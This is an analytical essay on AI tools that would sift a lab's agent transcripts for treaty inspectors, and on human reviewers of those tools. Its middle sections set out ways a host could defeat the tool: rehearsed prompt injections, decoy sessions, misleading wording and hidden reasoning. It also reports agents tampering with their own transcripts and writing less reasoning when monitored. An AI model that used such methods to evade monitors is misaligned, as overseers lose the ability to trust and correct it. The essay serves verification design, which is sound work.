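In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that scientists had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers they posted online. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers. The authors had formatted the instructions so that people wouldn't notice them but software would still read them. Ten papers asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three listed strengths to praise and told the model to play down any weaknesses. Lin treats 18 as a minimum, because authors could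 include an instruction in the version they sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper.

Instructions like these can work. Lin cites research in which they raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, and also cites a success rate of 98.6% across different language models. But the ones authors actually used may have been weaker. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of one. The model mentioned negatives despite the request not to, and it rated the paper very highly even without the instruction, so the test gave no evidence that the instruction had worked. Lin found that hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments.

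A sifting tool might benefit in the same way, because inspectors would ask it narrow questions instead of asking for a general opinion. The choice of model would also matter. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that some AI reviewers are highly vulnerable to manipulation while others are considerably more resistant. However, a state hiding a research programme would have much more reason to check that its instruction worked than a researcher submitting a paper would.

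### Success rates on recent models

Leading models have become harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, 4.7% of the time. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* give results for later Claude models, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers one of OpenAI's models. The tests differ, so not all the rates in the table are comparable.

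| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, ten attempts | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 100 attempts | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browsing, safeguards off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browsing, safeguards on | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
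| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, attacks in the user's own message | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, attacks in material the model reads | 3.77% |

The last row most closely resembles an inspection, because attacks on a sifting tool would appear in the material it reads. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 75 times as often on attacks of this kind as on attacks in the user's message.

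Repeated attempts helped the attackers of Opus 4.5, but less than they would have if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success. In that case, ten attempts would produce at least one success 38% of the time, and 100 attempts would do so 99% of the time. The measured rate after 100 attempts was 63%, which suggests that the model was reliably safe in some situations and weak in others. A host that could practise in private would look for the situations where the model was weak.

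No attack succeeded against Opus 5, which is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to show that such attacks never work. If the scenarios were a random sample, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Average success rates can also understate what a host could achieve, because a sensible host would rehearse an injection and then use the same text in every incriminating transcript. Suppose the invented lab put an injection into each of its 50 incriminating transcripts. If each injection had an independent 3.77% chance of working, about two would work. The tool would read the other 48 transcripts normally, and each would now contain a suspicious instruction as well as a violation. If the lab instead used one text that had worked in rehearsal, the tool might miss all 50.

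### Attack prompts in a safety team's files

AI labs test their own models against prompt injection, so they need collections of attacks. Suppose the invented lab's safety team has stored 5,000 attack prompts. The sifting tool has to search these files too, because a host could hide forbidden work anywhere. If the prompts worked on the tool as often as OpenAI's attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, about 190 would succeed. Without anyone at the lab intending it, the tool might skip a file, or mark a session as compliant because a prompt contained an instruction to do so.

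Inspectors who find an injection can't assume that the host planted it. It might have come from a web page an agent visited, since a transcript includes what the agent read. An agent might also have written it without anyone's knowledge. During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

The hidden instructions in research papers led to a similar argument about intent. One defence was that the instructions were a trap for "lazy reviewers" who used AI against the rules. Lin replies that a real trap wouldn't benefit the person who set it. It could, for example, tell the model to review a different paper. Even so, Lin doesn't assume malice, and points out that many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

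Treaty inspectors could ask who would benefit from an injection, and when and where it appeared. A general attack prompt in a test set that is older than the treaty is probably just test material. It would be much harder to find an innocent explanation for text that mentions the treaty's criteria and appears in a session that launched a large job. These signs aren't proof either way, because a conscientious safety team might test whether its agents would try to deceive inspectors, and a dishonest host might store its tailored attacks in the safety team's folder as cover.

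A treaty could require labs to declare such collections before an inspection, so that people could read them without relying on the tool. This would also be safer if some of the text triggered a backdoor in the tool. One person would need about four weeks to read 5,000 prompts at two minutes each. If inspectors skipped the collections, they would become a good place for a lab to hide other records.

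### Ordinary words for restricted work

Wording can sway an AI judge even when it contains no instructions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites experiments in which rewriting a paper's abstract without changing its meaning raised the paper's scores from AI reviewers. In another, AI reviewers favourably assessed papers that agents had written without doing any real experiments.

An agent's account of its own work can mislead a monitor too. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when an agent's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

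Under the invented rule, a lab can't do much with wording to disguise how much compute a job used or which account launched it. It can more easily misrepresent the experiment's purpose and whether a human directed it. A researcher could describe a new training method as a reliability check, or a manager could send agents a vague sentence every morning so that each transcript contains some human instruction.

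Inspectors could make the tool less dependent on the host's descriptions by having it assess the code and measurements before it reads the notes. It should then flag mismatches, such as a supposed reliability check that measures only programming ability. Inspectors could also test the tool for this weakness in advance by rewording the notes in mock projects, leaving the code and jobs unchanged, and seeing which flags disappear.

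Three people who sit together could probably keep up a false vocabulary for months in their chat messages, code comments and experiment notes. A large team would struggle to do this, and a new employee might ask what the words really meant.

### Burying records in bulk

Suppose the host has its agents produce 90 million extra sessions of harmless work, so that the invented lab now holds 100 million transcripts. The tool would be as likely as before to flag each of the 50 violations. But if it wrongly flags 0.9% of clean transcripts, as o4-mini did in the StepShield test, it would now raise 900,000 false alarms instead of 90,000. Checking them would take 83 person-years instead of eight. Inspectors who relied on random sampling would need to read 6 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding a violation, up from 600,000.

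Filtering by job records would undo most of this, because it would exclude sessions that launch no job. The host would then have to launch real jobs as decoys. If each decoy performed 10^21 operations, 100,000 of them would use about 8% of what the invented lab's 100,000 chips could do in a year. A host might give up that much computing to protect a decisive lead. It would give up less if the decoys were experiments the lab wanted to run anyway, with a person properly in charge of each.

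Growing use of agents will have some of the same effect, even if no one plans to deceive. Grouping near-identical sessions would help, but a host could then hide a forbidden session by making it look like thousands of permitted ones.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Inspectors may also find less in the records because models can do more without writing down their reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind this finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

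In one test, the institute's researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

Designing an experiment is different from solving a competition problem, but the result suggests that the invented rule may be hard to enforce. Inspectors want to know whether an agent chose the hypothesis itself. If the agent can do that without writing about it, the transcript may contain only a general request, a configuration file and a command to launch the job. Inspectors could still establish how much compute the job used and who submitted it. But they would have less evidence of what the experiment was for, and they might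 not be able to tell an agent's idea from one that a researcher had suggested elsewhere.

Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI found agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Agents at an inspected lab might react the same way if they knew about the treaty.

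In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect models' written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. They found that better base models can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect. However, when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs, their reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that agents had successfully falsified it.

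Registering each experiment's hypothesis in advance would give inspectors a record to read, but they couldn't be sure that an agent had written down its real reason for running the experiment.

### Whether to publish the tool

If the parties publish the tool, both can examine it for leaks and bias, and the host can rerun it to contest a flag. But the host can also run the tool on its own incriminating records before the inspectors arrive and rewrite them until the tool flags nothing.

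This kind of preparation can make a tool miss far more. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a retired monitor built on GPT-5.4 missed 0.2% to 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests but 23% once researchers had optimised the attacks. Treaty parties that measured a tool's recall only on violations not adapted to evade it could badly overestimate how well it would do against a prepared host.

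A secret tool is harder to rehearse against, but the host cannot check what it searches for or whether it treats both countries alike. The tool might not stay secret, either, because it runs inside the host's building and each round of flags tells the host more about what triggers a flag. After several inspections, a host could build a fair imitation to practise on.

One compromise would be to keep only the choice of tool secret. The parties could approve 20 versions with different models and prompts, then draw three at random when an inspection begins. If a host had disguised its records from 15 of the 20, it would have a 40% chance that all three came from those 15. The host could still test its records against all 20 beforehand, so the scheme helps only if records that mislead one version often don't mislead another.

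If each side brings its own model into a sealed room, they have less to argue about. The software that confines the models can be public, and the inspecting party can keep its own model and prompts secret until it uses something the model flagged as evidence against the host. The host could then practice writing records that mislead that version, so the inspecting party should have another ready.

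### Limiting what a bad record can do

Prompt injection can work even when the model has been told to treat records as data and never obey instructions in them, because language models don't follow this rule perfectly. Ordinary software can enforce a stricter version of the rule by giving the model one record at a time, accepting only a few fixed answers, and storing each answer where the model can't change it. The model reading the record can't open other files, edit the criteria or delete a flag, so a successful injection affects the answer for one record rather than the whole search.

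A drawback of the separation is that a tool that reads one record at a time can't follow a project from a transcript to a chat channel. Agents could follow projects this way for flagged records only, with people supervising them more closely.

Software can also look for text that people can't see. Lin recommends comparing a document's stored text with the text that another program recognises in an image of the page. Someone should read any sentence that appears only in the stored version. The rule that a blocked record counts as flagged should also cover records that produce a strange answer, although the safety team's attack prompts would add to the false alarms. None of this helps against misleading wording, since a false description of an experiment contains no instruction to block.

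Using several different models should help more against prompt injections than against persuasive wording. An injection that works on one model may well fail on another, because models differ greatly in their resistance. But *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* also reports that AI reviews of papers are more alike than human reviews. If models share preferences in writing, a well-chosen description could persuade all of them.

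People who read random samples can notice tricks that no model flags. If a host put a suspicious instruction into 1% of its transcripts, a sample of 300 would probably include at least one of them. A host can't avoid this check by rehearsing, as long as the inspectors choose the sample themselves and the host can't alter the records afterwards. Random sampling is much less useful against a disguise used in only 50 transcripts.

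The best defence against rehearsal may be to search the same records again in later years, with tools the host has not been able to practise against. If inspectors do this once a year for five years, and each new tool has an independent 20% chance of exposing a hidden project, the chance that at least one search succeeds is 67%.

Later searches can't recover reasoning that a model never wrote down, and inspectors can't rely on them if the host can edit or delete the archive. Inspectors would need to take hashes of the records soon after the lab creates them, and the treaty would have to treat a missing file as a violation in itself.

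### What a host risks by cheating

Cryptographers use the term "covert adversary" for an opponent who will cheat only if it can avoid getting caught. Ordinary computer security also faces attackers who don't mind being caught, such as criminals who fail repeatedly and keep trying. A treaty party with a secret programme resembles a covert adversary, because its rivals may abandon the agreement and start racing if inspectors expose the programme even once. Since inspectors need to find only one incriminating record, the host has to get all of them past every check.

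Scher and Thiergart argue on similar grounds that a classifier can be useful even if it misses many violations. Suppose the host has rehearsed so well that each incriminating transcript has a 98% chance of getting past the tool. If the chances are independent, the tool still has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 50 such transcripts. The host also can't be sure of its own estimate of these chances, especially if it doesn't know which tool the inspectors will use now or in five years.

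Trying to mislead the tool adds to a lab's risk. A lab can often explain an ambiguous experiment, but it would have trouble explaining why a configuration file contains a message to the inspectors' AI. A cautious host might therefore avoid prompt injections and rely on bland wording, which leaves less obvious evidence.

The argument is much weaker for a small project. With five transcripts instead of 50, the same tool has only a 10% chance of flagging at least one. The chances of catching each transcript are also unlikely to be independent, since a disguise that works once will probably work on the whole project. A tool that misses 98% of violations might then have little more than a 2% chance of finding the project, whether it left five transcripts or 50.

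Deterrence also depends on what happens after a record is flagged. If the host can pass off an injection as a safety team's test file, discovery may have few consequences for it. A state that expects a decisive advantage within months may also not care what inspectors find a year later.

Penalties also can't deter a government from something it doesn't know about. If agents at the lab started a forbidden experiment on their own and disguised the records, the host might first hear of it from the inspectors.

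## What inspectors need to know to use and check the tool

Before inspectors tell a host that its own agents broke the rule, they need to understand the records well enough to be sure. AI might reduce how much they have to learn, but somebody still has to decide what to ask the tool and whether to believe its answers. A current model can explain an unfamiliar training method, translate a chat between Chinese researchers or work out how much compute a job used. A weapons inspector with no background in machine learning could learn a lot from it in an afternoon.

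### One flag at the invented lab

Suppose the treaty limits compute to 10^21 operations, and the tool flags a session in which an agent launched a job called "dedup-check-3". The tool labelled the job a capability experiment above the limit, with no human direction.

The inspector starts by estimating the compute from the job record, which shows 64 H100 chips running for two days. If each ran at 40% of its peak of 10^15 operations per second, together they would perform about 4.4 × 10^21 operations, more than four times the limit. The tool can do this calculation too, but the inspector should know that an H100's peak speed roughly doubles when it works with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, so the total depends on a setting in the configuration file. This job is over the limit with either setting.

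The purpose is harder to establish. "Dedup" is short for deduplication, which means removing repeated documents from training data, and the experiment log describes a routine check that the cleaning worked. The log also contains programming scores, but a researcher might collect those to make sure the cleaning hadn't damaged the model. The experiment's design is better evidence. The job trained four small models on different mixtures of code and ordinary text, and the agent kept the mixture with the best programming score, which isn't necessary for checking whether repeated documents were removed. An inspector who has run experiments would probably notice this quickly, but one who hasn't would have to choose between the log's description and the tool's label.

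The transcript contains one instruction from a person: "Go ahead with option B from the plan." The tool found no plan. The host had handed over every kind of record on the treaty's list, but this lab writes its research plans in shared documents, which aren't on the list. Someone who had worked at a lab would expect such documents and ask for them. A good model might also suggest requesting them, if the inspector thought to ask it what records a lab like this normally keeps.

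The inspector then interviews the researcher. Asking why she wanted four mixtures and what result she expected would be better than asking "Did you direct this experiment?", which she could answer with a simple yes. Next, the inspector requests the plan's edit history, which shows that she wrote option B herself, including the mixtures, the day before the launch. The job was a capability experiment above the limit, but a person directed it, so the flag was a false alarm.

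The mistake probably affects other sessions. The tool took a missing description to mean that the person gave no direction, and it might do so wherever a person refers to a plan. It could also make the opposite mistake and count "go ahead with option B" as a person's direction when an agent wrote option B. The inspectors should rewrite the criterion so that a reference to a missing document counts as unresolved, get the plans, and rerun the tool on the sessions that refer to them.

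Criteria can be even worse if a model writes them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a model split questions into smaller ones for people to answer. When the question was whether an AI in a conversation was being deceptive, the model wrote smaller questions about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about deception.

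### How well people check an AI's work

Expertise still matters when an AI does most of the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six small programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. Beginners fixed it in 17% of their cases, intermediate programmers in 39% and advanced programmers in 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

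The participants rarely knew they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Like an inspection, the task requires the reader to find a problem in work that looks finished. But the participants wanted to finish and move on, whereas inspectors would expect to find problems.

People without expertise can do about as well as the tool by following its answers, but doing so doesn't help them catch its mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested over 420 members of the public on questions that included transcripts of AI agents that might be carrying out sabotage. On the questions where GPT-5-mini had the lowest confidence, they showed people the model's two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but only 5.3 points where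 it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Trained inspectors should do better than these participants, and current models are much stronger than GPT-5-mini.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results from legal documents. It tested an assistant for people who check whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The reviewers caught most, but not all, of the assistant's mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its wrong advice hurt. On most requirements, the reviewers and the assistant together did better than the assistant alone. These results probably carry over best to inspectors' factual checks, such as whether a job had a registered plan.

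A tool can influence even experts. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI reviews changed where they looked. Inspectors could similarly spend their visit on what the tool flagged and never look at a project it missed.

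A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested ways of showing people what a web-browsing agent had done. The best design helped people find errors 0.65 standard deviations faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. When people using it missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than users of the old display. The study had only 12 participants, so these figures are rough, but few other experiments come as close to reading agent transcripts.

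People in these studies often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, even though the browser showed only two in the cart. An inspector can avoid this by checking a transcript against the job records instead of relying on a summary. Transect, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in October 2026, is meant to help evaluators check their interpretation of an agent's work against its transcript.

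### Whether inspectors would lose their skills

Inspectors who learn about AI research by asking the tool for answers may learn less than they think. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish measurably faster. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The decline was mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

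A study by Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, especially among people who had used it to explain concepts. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more capable ones may have asked better questions. Still, it seems sensible for new inspectors to have the tool explain a configuration file and then judge the experiment themselves.

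Whether people lose a skill they already have is less clear. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

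A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after, which was not a significant difference. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but their results afterwards did not differ significantly from those at the start.

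The two studies provide little evidence about inspectors, because spotting a growth on a moving image is a very different skill from working out what an experiment was for. In any case, elusion tests would give inspectors regular practice at judging records without the tool's help.

### Hiring people who can do this

The best candidates would have run experiments at a leading lab, and labs pay such people far more than arms control bodies do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, contrast the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors with that of senior frontier AI engineers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the pay range in that office's 2025 job postings, and the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists the institute's pay bands.

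| Employer | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $55,000 to $120,000 |
| IAEA and OPCW | $80,000 to $130,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $195,000) |
| Frontier AI labs, senior engineers | $500,000 to $3 million |

Governments could afford to close much of this pay gap. A hundred inspectors on $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is small for a treaty meant to prevent a race to superintelligence. The harder problem may be public pay scales, since an inspector on $1 million would earn far more than the head of the treaty body. The UK institute partly avoids this problem by paying a technical allowance, which makes up nearly half of its top salary.

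The institute's experience suggests that some people will accept a large pay cut. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of its employees gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages for what some call a "tour of duty" in government. But they get to test unreleased models and publish research. Inspectors would spend months in a sealed room reading another country's logs, with no right to talk about them, so the job would probably attract fewer people.

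The institute also has no regulatory power, and its researchers aren't told how the leading models are trained. The EU AI Office can demand information and access to models, but it has struggled to hire. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's staff work on AI safety. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units enforcing the rules employ 71 people and expect about 40 more in 2027.

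The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists one-year contracts, extendable to a total of six years and open only to EU citizens. According to Transformer, hiring takes months, some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, and there is pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities. A treaty body might face pressure to balance many more nationalities, and few of those countries have people who have worked at a frontier lab.

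METR relies on access granted by AI companies rather than on a large inspectorate. For its 2026 report on four AI companies, the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how one tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a malicious Claude could get away with running copies of itself. Evidently, a few skilled people can learn a lot in a short visit when a company helps them.

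A treaty inspector can't count on that help. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with the companies and that this influenced which redactions it challenged. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and it did not think its methods would work against a developer trying to game the review.

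Governments could also lend inspectors and keep paying them, as they did for UNSCOM in Iraq. This gives a new body experts quickly, but their loyalties may be divided. After reports that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq, the Security Council replaced it in 1999 with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. In a treaty between two states, divided loyalty matters less because each side expects the other's inspectors to work for their own government. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that the parties supplied their own inspectors in 58 of 61 verification arrangements under bilateral agreements.

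The most qualified American inspectors would probably come from American labs, and a Chinese host would worry that they might take its research back to their old employers. The treaty could require inspectors to sell their shares and stay away from AI labs for a few years after an inspection, but both conditions would make recruitment harder.

The OPCW limits most professional staff to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say drives experienced people away. For AI inspectors, a limit like this might do more harm to inspection skills, such as interviewing researchers and noticing missing records, than to technical knowledge. AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, so someone who left a lab seven years ago would be badly out of date anyway.

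Inspectors need to take part in inspections to learn those skills. OPCW (2022) noted that the pandemic had given new inspectors far fewer chances to gain experience. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) dealt with the continued use of former inspectors to preserve expertise, and in 2025 the OPCW allowed up to 20 posts to go to former staff, normally after a break of at least three years. An AI treaty might cover only a handful of labs, so its inspectors would do few real inspections and would need mock ones to stay in practice.

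Not every inspector needs to have worked at a lab. A team of ten might include two people who have run large experiments, one who knows the software that assigns chips to jobs, and others who can interview staff, read Chinese or keep track of evidence. At that ratio, a treaty body with 100 inspectors would need about 20 former lab researchers, which seems achievable.

### Keeping human checks effective

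The easiest remedy for over-reliance may be to hide the tool's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Google DeepMind in which people judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. An assistant could show them search results and quotations, its reasoning, its verdict, or a combination of these. The main comparison used sentences on which the assistant had low confidence.

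Showing people only the search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided readers when it was wrong. After readers had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing everything, including the assistant's confidence, lowered their accuracy.

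Judging an experiment is harder than fact-checking a sentence, but inspectors could use the same approach. The tool would show them the job record, the relevant lines of the transcript and any messages that mention the experiment, and they would write down their own answer before seeing the tool's label. They would still know that the tool had flagged the record, unless unflagged records were mixed in. If one record in five were unflagged, inspectors would have 25% more to read.

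In blind double reading, two people judge a record without seeing each other's answers. If each misses 34% of violations, as Redgrave's junior reviewers did, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 12% of them. In practice the gain is smaller. The DeepMind readers were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% when the majority of the five or six readers for each sentence decided. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Readers from rival states might share fewer mistakes than people with the same training, so it makes sense to pair them.

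Planted errors can keep readers alert and show how much they miss. Someone inserts a record that they know the tool has labeled wrongly, and checks whether the reader notices. If one flag in 20 were a planted error, a reader would see 60 of them in 1,200 flags, and reviewing those flags would take 200 hours at ten minutes per flag. If the reader caught all 60, inspectors could be 95% confident that the reader misses at most 5% of errors like these.

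The plants may need to be frequent. In the programming experiment, people who had just seen the agent fail visibly caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. These numbers are small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for that. Feedback might help too. Participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could explain some of the improvement.

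A second model could generate an argument against each flag. Jain and colleagues tried something similar by showing readers two AI arguments, one for each answer. Readers did no better or worse than they did without help, and may have ignored both arguments. The second model might be more useful if it searched for records the first one missed, such as the plan containing option B. The inspector could then check a document instead of deciding which argument is better.

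### When the tool understands the research better

All these methods assume that a person who looks carefully can recognise the right answer. As models improve, inspectors may approve conclusions they can't assess. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Inspectors with thousands of false alarms to check would be tempted to take similar shortcuts.

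Some evidence already suggests that human judgement adds little to a model's. On the eight sets of questions Xu and colleagues used for this comparison, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer among human readers was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The best method of choosing between their answers was right 69.3% of the time, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The readers weren't experts, but newer models would also be harder to beat.

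People and the model did make different kinds of mistakes. In the sabotage transcripts, people noticed behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while the model caught sabotage hidden in routine technical work. An inspector who didn't understand any of the experiments might likewise find it odd that a researcher approved 40 of them in three minutes. But on questions about deception, the model's confidence didn't indicate when it was wrong, so inspectors would need to review some of its confident answers as well as the cases it was unsure about.

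A person can also check many facts without understanding the research. For example, an inspector who doesn't know why the mixture of training data matters can still see from the edit history of option B who wrote it and when. These checks would remain useful for finding out who directed an experiment and how much compute it used. They would protect the host from false accusations, but they wouldn't reveal a violation that the tool had discarded.

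The objection is much harder to answer when the dispute is about an experiment's purpose. If an agent invents a training method that no inspector can follow, a person who signs the tool's assessment is trusting the tool. It would be better to admit this and have inspectors spend their time testing the tool on mock projects whose purpose they know. Those projects may be simpler than anything a leading lab's agents would design. Inspectors could ask another model to write harder ones, but they would then have to trust that model's account of what the experiments were for.
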